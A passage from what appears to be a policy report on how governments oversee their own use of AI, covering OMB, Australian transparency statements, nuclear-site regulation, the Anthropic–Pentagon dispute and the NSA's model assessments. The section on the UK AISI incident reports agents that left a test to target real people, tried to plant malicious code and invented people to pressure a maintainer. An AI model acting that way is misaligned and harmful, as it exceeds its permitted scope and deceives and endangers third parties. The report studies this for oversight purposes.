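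GAO recommended that OMB update its guidance or get agencies to share what they had learned. OMB didn't comment on the draft GAO sent it for review. It may still adopt the recommendations, since agencies usually adopt most of GAO's advice. But an agency that handles private data badly could reasonably say that OMB never told it what to look for.

### Australia's transparency statements

Australia's policy on AI in government is much less demanding than OMB's. It required most federal agencies to name an official responsible for AI and, by February 2025, to publish a statement about how they use it. When Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair looked for the statements six months after the deadline, they couldn't find a public list of them, or even of the agencies that had to publish them (*AI Transparency in Practice*, 2026).

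The Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, later gave Weatherall and her colleagues its own list of 92 bodies and seemed to believe that all of them had complied. The list included the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which ceased operations in 2014, and the researchers couldn't find a statement or a website for it. They also couldn't find statements from 30 bodies that the policy might cover, including the National Disability Insurance Agency and the Reserve Bank, though they accept that some of the 30 may be exempt.

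They eventually collected 110 statements and read them all:

- 14 said that the body didn't use AI, and another five were too vague to tell;
- 11 didn't say whether the body had appointed a responsible official, although eight of those bodies used AI;
- 14 didn't mention human oversight, although seven of those bodies used AI;
- 19 repeated or paraphrased the official standard without adding anything useful.

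The Treasury's statement is a good example of the last group. The Treasury denies using any AI that people deal with directly, or that affects them significantly, "without human intervention". This could mean that the public never deals with its AI, that the effects are small, or that the effects are large but an official is involved somewhere. Weatherall and colleagues blame this ambiguity on the standard, which combines three different questions, rather than on the Treasury. A claimant in the benefits case would need to know which of the three was true.

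The policy creates no consequences for agencies that ignore it, and Australian courts are reluctant to enforce a policy as law. Even so, officials evidently disclose some things without the threat of a penalty. The agency that registers trade marks described a fully automated tool that the public uses, and 23 bodies that weren't on the official list also published statements.

From December 10, 2026, an amendment to Australia's privacy law will require many agencies, as well as companies, to include information about automated decisions in their privacy policies. The Information Commissioner enforces that law. If agencies' privacy policies are more informative than their AI statements, this would suggest that the threat of enforcement helps.

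### The Energy Department's nuclear sites

The US Energy Department has long policed itself in a field where mistakes can be very dangerous. It owns the sites that made America's nuclear weapons, and it sets and enforces the nuclear safety rules at most of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial reactors, mostly has no authority over these sites.

In June 1989 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided one of the Department of Energy's sites, the Rocky Flats plant near Denver. Rockwell, the contractor that made plutonium parts for bombs there, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged nobody at the department, which owned the plant and supervised the work. The department now expects to spend more than $500 billion to clean up its old sites. Self-regulation is not to blame for all of that bill,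 because secrecy and the hurry of the Cold War explain much of it.

States had trouble punishing the department too. Ohio tried to fine it for pollution from a uranium plant at Fernald, but in 1992 the Supreme Court held that Congress hadn't clearly allowed states to fine the federal government for past violations of the water and hazardous waste laws. Congress changed the hazardous waste law within six months to allow such fines. So a legislature can expose an agency to fines, but it has to do so explicitly.

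Congress had already created a watchdog with fewer powers, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Since 1989 this small, independent body of technical experts has inspected the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites and made recommendations. It can't fine the department or close a building, but the energy secretary has to accept or reject each formal recommendation publicly. Secretaries have accepted nearly all of them, though the department has often taken years to carry them out.

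An AI safety institute could work like this board. It would test a ministry's model and publish what it found, and the minister would have to reply in public. The institute would need a very clear legal right to information. In 2018 an Energy Department order restricted what the department's staff could share with the board, and the board protested that this would make its job harder. Congress strengthened the board's right of access the following year.

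The department has considered a stronger alternative. In 1996 it announced that outsiders would regulate its nuclear safety, and it tested this at a few sites with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A new energy secretary dropped the plan in 1999.

### Britain's Information Commissioner

Britain's Information Commissioner can fine public bodies but usually chooses not to. In June 2022 the Commissioner, John Edwards, announced a two-year trial in which he would respond to most breaches of data protection law by public bodies with a reprimand, a published criticism that carries no penalty, and save fines for the worst cases. He reasoned that fining a hospital or a council harms the victims again by taking money from services they use. He kept the policy after the trial ended.

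The discounts can be large. In 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland accidentally published the surnames and other details of its entire workforce, about 9,500 people, some of whom are terrorist targets. The Commissioner fined the service £750,000 and said the fine would have been £5.6 million without the policy. In another case, the Commissioner took no enforcement action after a Defence Ministry official leaked the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had asked to move to Britain, many of them in danger from the Taliban.

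The UK Information Commissioner treated two users of facial recognition differently in 2024. He ordered Serco Leisure, a company that runs leisure centres, to stop using it to monitor staff attendance. He only reprimanded a school in Essex that had used it to take lunch payments without first assessing the risks to pupils. But the school had already started to put things right, so the difference may have had little to do with whether the organisation was public or private.

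Konisky and Teodoro's theory predicts this kind of leniency. A regulator has good reason to issue a reprimand instead of a fine if it knows the fine will hurt the public and may not change how officials behave. The Dutch authority nonetheless fined the tax administration over the childcare benefits scandal.

The Commissioner can also order a department to change its practices instead of reprimanding or fining it. In March 2024 the Commissioner issued an enforcement notice ordering the Home Office to correct its policies and guidance, after the department had made hundreds of migrants wear GPS tags without properly assessing the effect on their privacy. In the benefits case, an order to stop using the fraud model until an official reads each file would help claimants more than a fine of any size, and it wouldn't take money from the welfare budget.

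### When the institute is the user

An institute that inspected other public bodies would also use powerful AI itself. In July 2026, UK AISI was running a routine test of how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took actions outside the test that affected or targeted real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

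The developers' models behaved badly, but UK AISI had made some of the decisions that let them do so. To see what the models could do, it had given the agents internet access and arranged for some of the developers' safeguards to be off. This was common practice, and UK AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider it as the models improved. In some runs it had also set up the task wrongly, so that it appeared to the agent to have no legitimate solution. Nobody had built monitoring to watch the test as it ran. The agents' activity began on July 25, and general security monitoring picked up suspicious traffic on July 28.

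UK AISI staff shut the runs down within about an hour of noticing, worked with the code-hosting site GitHub to remove what the agents had left there, and published a report on August 4, a week after the discovery. California gives developers about twice as long to report, and UK AISI had no comparable AI law to obey. The institute was far more open than the Australian officials who wrote the Robodebt proposal.

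UK AISI, which had designed the test, and Anthropic, which had built the model responsible for most of the trouble, then investigated why the models had acted as they did. Both had a stake in the answer, and they published their findings on the same day in October. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that 9 of the 43 runs with its model had gone wrong. UK AISI noted in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that Anthropic had done its analysis independently.

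UK AISI's technical team scrutinised the model closely. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the test in a simulation. The model often gave bad reasons for believing that its targets weren't real. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The team found similar results in models from other companies. This is valuable research that few regulators could have done. But the team was studying the model's behaviour, which is a separate question from whether UK AISI had taken enough care when it connected that model to the internet.

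UK AISI mostly answered the question about its own conduct itself. In August it said it intended to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review, and that the two were still working out what the review would cover. METR doesn't seem to have published a review by early December. An outside regulator could have decided what to investigate and demanded the records without the institute's agreement.

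## Government as customer, military user and overseer of the same companies

Most governments with an AI safety institute also buy models from the companies that the institute tests. A government that depends on a model has a reason to be lenient with its developer. Suppose an institute finds that outsiders can manipulate a model the army uses into revealing secret documents. The safest advice might be to switch the model off, but the army would then have to work without it until it had a replacement. When President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February 2026, he gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months, even though he accused the company of endangering American troops.

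A government can also use its power over a company to get better contract terms. An official negotiating a licence could hint that the safety review might go badly, and the company would struggle to prove the two were connected. There is more public evidence of this kind of pressure than of leniency, mostly because Anthropic sued. Leniency is harder to see because officials don't publish the warnings they decide not to give.

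### Purchasing rules as regulation

A government can change how companies behave by deciding what it will buy. OMB did this in April 2025 with M-25-22, the procurement memorandum it issued alongside M-25-21. Agencies' new AI contracts must bar suppliers from training their commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its explicit consent. Agencies must also avoid becoming dependent on one supplier, for example by making sure they can move their data elsewhere. Congress has not passed a law requiring AI companies in general to do these things.

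OMB's later memorandum on "unbiased" language models affects what a model tells its users. Under the July 2025 executive order behind it, a supplier that breaks the order's principles and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. A company would probably plan for this as it would for a fine, although legally it isn't one.

Terms like these can spread beyond government because companies often prefer to maintain one version of a product. The law firm Ropes & Gray, citing California's certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state, warns that a standard adopted for one purpose can quickly set expectations for the wider market. Regulators normally publish a draft rule and answer public comments, but OMB can write such terms without doing either.

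Contract terms can also remove limits on the government's use of AI. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepted this wording could no longer prohibit any lawful military use of its model. Anthropic's terms prohibited two such uses.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

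The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. In it, Judge Rita Lin reviewed the emails, memoranda and sworn statements. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

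Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning weapons that select and kill people without a human decision. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude on a new military platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address. He told the Pentagon that the limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and repeatedly offered to help it move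 to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new wording. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since they imply that Claude is both too dangerous for the government to use and too important for it to go without.

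Amodei refused in public on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. He also said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. GSA immediately removed Claude from its USAi platform, and the Treasury and the State Department also stopped using Anthropic's products.

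The Pentagon wrote its justification afterwards. On March 2 Emil Michael, an under secretary who was also the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic, produced a four-page memorandum warning that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The department's regulations assign such risk assessments to a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

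Losing the contract would have cost Anthropic at most about $100 million a year, but the company estimated that the wider ban could cost it "multiple billions" in 2026. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the contract's yearly value, so the threat of the ban gave the Pentagon far more leverage than an ordinary customer has.

### What the courts decided

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had misused a 2010 provision on the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage military systems.

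Lin saw no real evidence of such a risk. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it couldn't trust the company to supply honest updates. Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and wrote that it could choose its supplier.

The Pentagon won the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). (The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", which made the Pentagon's case easier to make. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)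 reports that the majority found "ample support" for the view that continued use of Claude was a national security risk. One of the three judges dissented.

The two courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin saw retaliation for speech. The D.C. Circuit thought the designation came from the company's refusal to accept contract terms, according to the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The D.C. Circuit had earlier refused, in April, to suspend the designation, after weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

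On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). CCIA, a technology trade association, similarly complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply chain risk. On November 20, with the request apparently still undecided, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios expected the government, which had lost in California, to appeal against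 Lin's decision there (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)).

Together, the two rulings let the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but not from those contractors' work for other customers. Lin also ruled against the ban across civilian agencies.

Much of the dispute was about whether Anthropic could tamper with Claude after the Pentagon had installed it. CAISI could probably have answered this technical question quickly, and it had no contract to negotiate. But it might have found it hard to contradict the president in public. Government departments also disagreed about Anthropic. In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

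### Who limits government use when no regulator does

Thayer (2026) makes a serious argument for the Pentagon's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Michael claimed that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to one of its limits if the Pentagon called in real time, but no commander would want to wait for a company's answer while a missile was approaching.

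Letting companies decide also raises a democratic objection, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Another company might forbid uses that most voters support, such as missile defence, and the country's military policy would then depend partly on which supplier had won the contract.

Anthropic's best reply is that requiring uses to be "lawful" protects people only as well as the law does. The law hasn't stopped the government from buying Americans' location data from brokers without a warrant. A developer may also know better than its customer when a model is likely to fail. Anthropic also wasn't claiming a right to stay in the Pentagon's systems. Its lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government could decline to buy the model if it didn't meet the government's needs (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

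Neither side's solution is very good. A supplier's terms are a weak limit because the customer can switch to a supplier with looser ones, and Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns. A company can also change its terms at any time. But leaving everything to the Pentagon lets it set the limits on its own use of AI, at least until Congress or a court steps in.

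The same thing could happen with the fraud model in the benefits case. Its developer might ask for a contract term requiring an official to read the file before a flag can stop a payment. The welfare ministry could reasonably refuse and buy another model. If it also told every government contractor to stop doing business with the developer, other developers would learn not to suggest such terms. Parliament could settle the matter by writing the rule into benefits law, which would bind the ministry whichever model it bought. Congress could do the same for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

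### Executive Order 14409 and the National Security Agency

In June 2026 the government gave the National Security Agency (NSA), one of its biggest users of secret technology, a central role in assessing developers' models. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks. Under Trump's Executive Order 14409, it works with the Treasury and CISA to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models", which developers may share with the government up to 30 days early. A developer can also work with the government to choose which partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model next, according to Rosen and O'Brien in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*.

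The 30 days come before the release to partners, and the public may not get the model until later. Sharing a model early is voluntary, but a developer can't opt out of being assessed, as Breaking Defense (2026) points out, and the government doesn't always have to tell the developer the result.

CAISI has only a minor place in this arrangement. The agencies that write the benchmark must consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but the NSA's director doesn't have to before deciding whether a model is covered. CAISI still has its own testing agreements with developers and gets briefings from them.

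The advantages of giving the job to the NSA are that it knows more about hacking than most civilian offices and already has secure computers and staff with clearances. But the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens could fall below the threshold. Colleagues of Rosen and O'Brien at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wanted the government to include biological risks and to let qualified outsiders test models too. O'Brien also wanted the government to cover models that a company uses internally and never releases.

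The arrangement may already be stricter in practice than on paper. VandeHei (2026) reported on December 6, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the NSA sometimes slows the release of models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". He also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, and that the administration asked them to pause this work. It isn't clear whether all of them did. VandeHei didn't name his sources or the rejected models, so outsiders can't tell whether the decisions were sensible.

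The NSA also has a conflict of interest. According to news reports that Lin cited, it began using Anthropic's Mythos model around April, while the Pentagon, which it is part of, was still defending its blacklist in court. Part of the NSA's job is breaking codes, so it might also prefer to keep a new way of breaking them secret. It seems to have put defence first here, since VandeHei wrote that it published a warning about encryption sooner than even the companies had expected.

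### Whether CAISI stopped publishing

In June, CAISI was told to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order, according to Gizmodo, but this wasn't a complete ban on publishing. Besides the assessments of two Chinese models, NIST has since listed a joint exercise with UK AISI and guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. No American model is named in its summaries of this later work, although American companies released several major models in the same months. CAISI may well have tested those models and passed the results to officials. Whatever the reason for the omission, it benefits developers that also supply the government.

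### What applies instead of the civilian rules

The military and intelligence uses of AI that could do the most harm are largely exempt from the rules for other government uses. M-25-21 exempts national security systems, which include those used for intelligence work, commanding troops and controlling weapons. The legal definition of these systems leaves out routine administration, so a Pentagon payroll system isn't exempt.

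The EU AI Act's exemption for purely military and national security uses covers private contractors as well as public bodies. The exemption exists mainly because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. If a police force borrowed an army's surveillance system to look for burglars, the act would apply to that use.

Exempt agencies still have rules, but they mostly write and enforce their own. Since 2012, Pentagon policy has required that autonomous weapons let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy doesn't require a person to approve each strike, and the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. Like M-25-21, Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026 both promotes AI and restrains it. According to the Congressional Research Service, he told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available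 to their staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable, controllable and lawful.

Surveillance has stronger outside checks. The Constitution and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act limit what agencies may collect, and a special court hears some of their requests in secret. A watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, can also examine classified programmes, but Trump removed three of its members in January 2025, leaving it too few members to take formal decisions.

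### The argument for secrecy

Some of this has to be secret. If the NSA published its hacking benchmark, developers could train their models to score just below the threshold, and foreign spies could learn which attacks the NSA considers difficult. An institute that announced a weakness in a model used for air defence would help an enemy until the weakness was fixed. In the encryption case, officials reportedly feared that China would steal the companies' work.

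These reasons apply much better to technical details than to other information. The government could publish how many models it had assessed, how many it had delayed and for how long, without helping anyone hack. But it has been reluctant to explain even the voluntary framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that, after a freedom of information lawsuit, the government reached an agreement in September with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, but then declined to hand over key documents. Tech Policy Press's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects that secret decisions are hard to contest. A company that doesn't know the threshold can't show that the NSA applied it wrongly, or that a rival got easier treatment because the Pentagon needed the rival's model.

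### Whether an institute with cleared staff could oversee these uses

In February 2025, the British government renamed UK AISI and announced its partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, welcomed the prospect of UK AISI investigating military uses. But she warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" could clear systems before they were ready. She noted that attackers can exploit weaknesses in frontier models and extract sensitive training data, and that developers can't easily patch these problems. She wanted independent evaluation like that used for safety-critical systems, insulated from industry partnerships.

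Khlaaf was describing a risk, and there is no public evidence that UK AISI has approved an unready military system. The institute doesn't certify systems as safe, but an army that wants a model could easily treat a test that found nothing alarming as permission to use it. UK AISI also lacks the insulation Khlaaf asked for, because it relies on voluntary access from the same developers that want to sell to the Ministry of Defence.

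An institute with cleared staff could still do much of the work of testing military AI. It could test whether an enemy can manipulate a model, whether the model invents facts in intelligence summaries, and whether a new version behaves differently from the last. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board already uses cleared experts to inspect secret weapons sites, so clearances are no great obstacle. Judging a targeting system is harder because the testers would need to know what commanders see, how long they have to decide and how often they overrule the system. They would also need military specialists and lawyers to interpret the answers.

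The harder problem is whom the institute would report to. If it reported only to the defence minister, the minister could ignore a bad result and classify it. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a better model. The Commissioner is a senior judge whose office inspects the intelligence agencies' surveillance and has a panel of technical advisers. The prime minister must present the Commissioner's annual report to Parliament but can leave out parts that would harm national security. UK AISI could test AI systems for the Commissioner, but Parliament would have to extend the Commissioner's powers beyond surveillance to weapons and other uses.

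In the United States, the reports should go to the congressional committees that oversee the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, whose members can read classified material. CAISI could supply testers, but it shouldn't decide what Congress sees, because it answers to the president, who also commands the Pentagon. GAO would be a safer channel for military systems, since it works for Congress and already audits the Pentagon. Intelligence agencies have long resisted its audits, so Congress would probably need to give it a clearer right of access to those agencies. The committees couldn't order a commander to stop using a model that had failed its tests, but they could try to cut off its funding.
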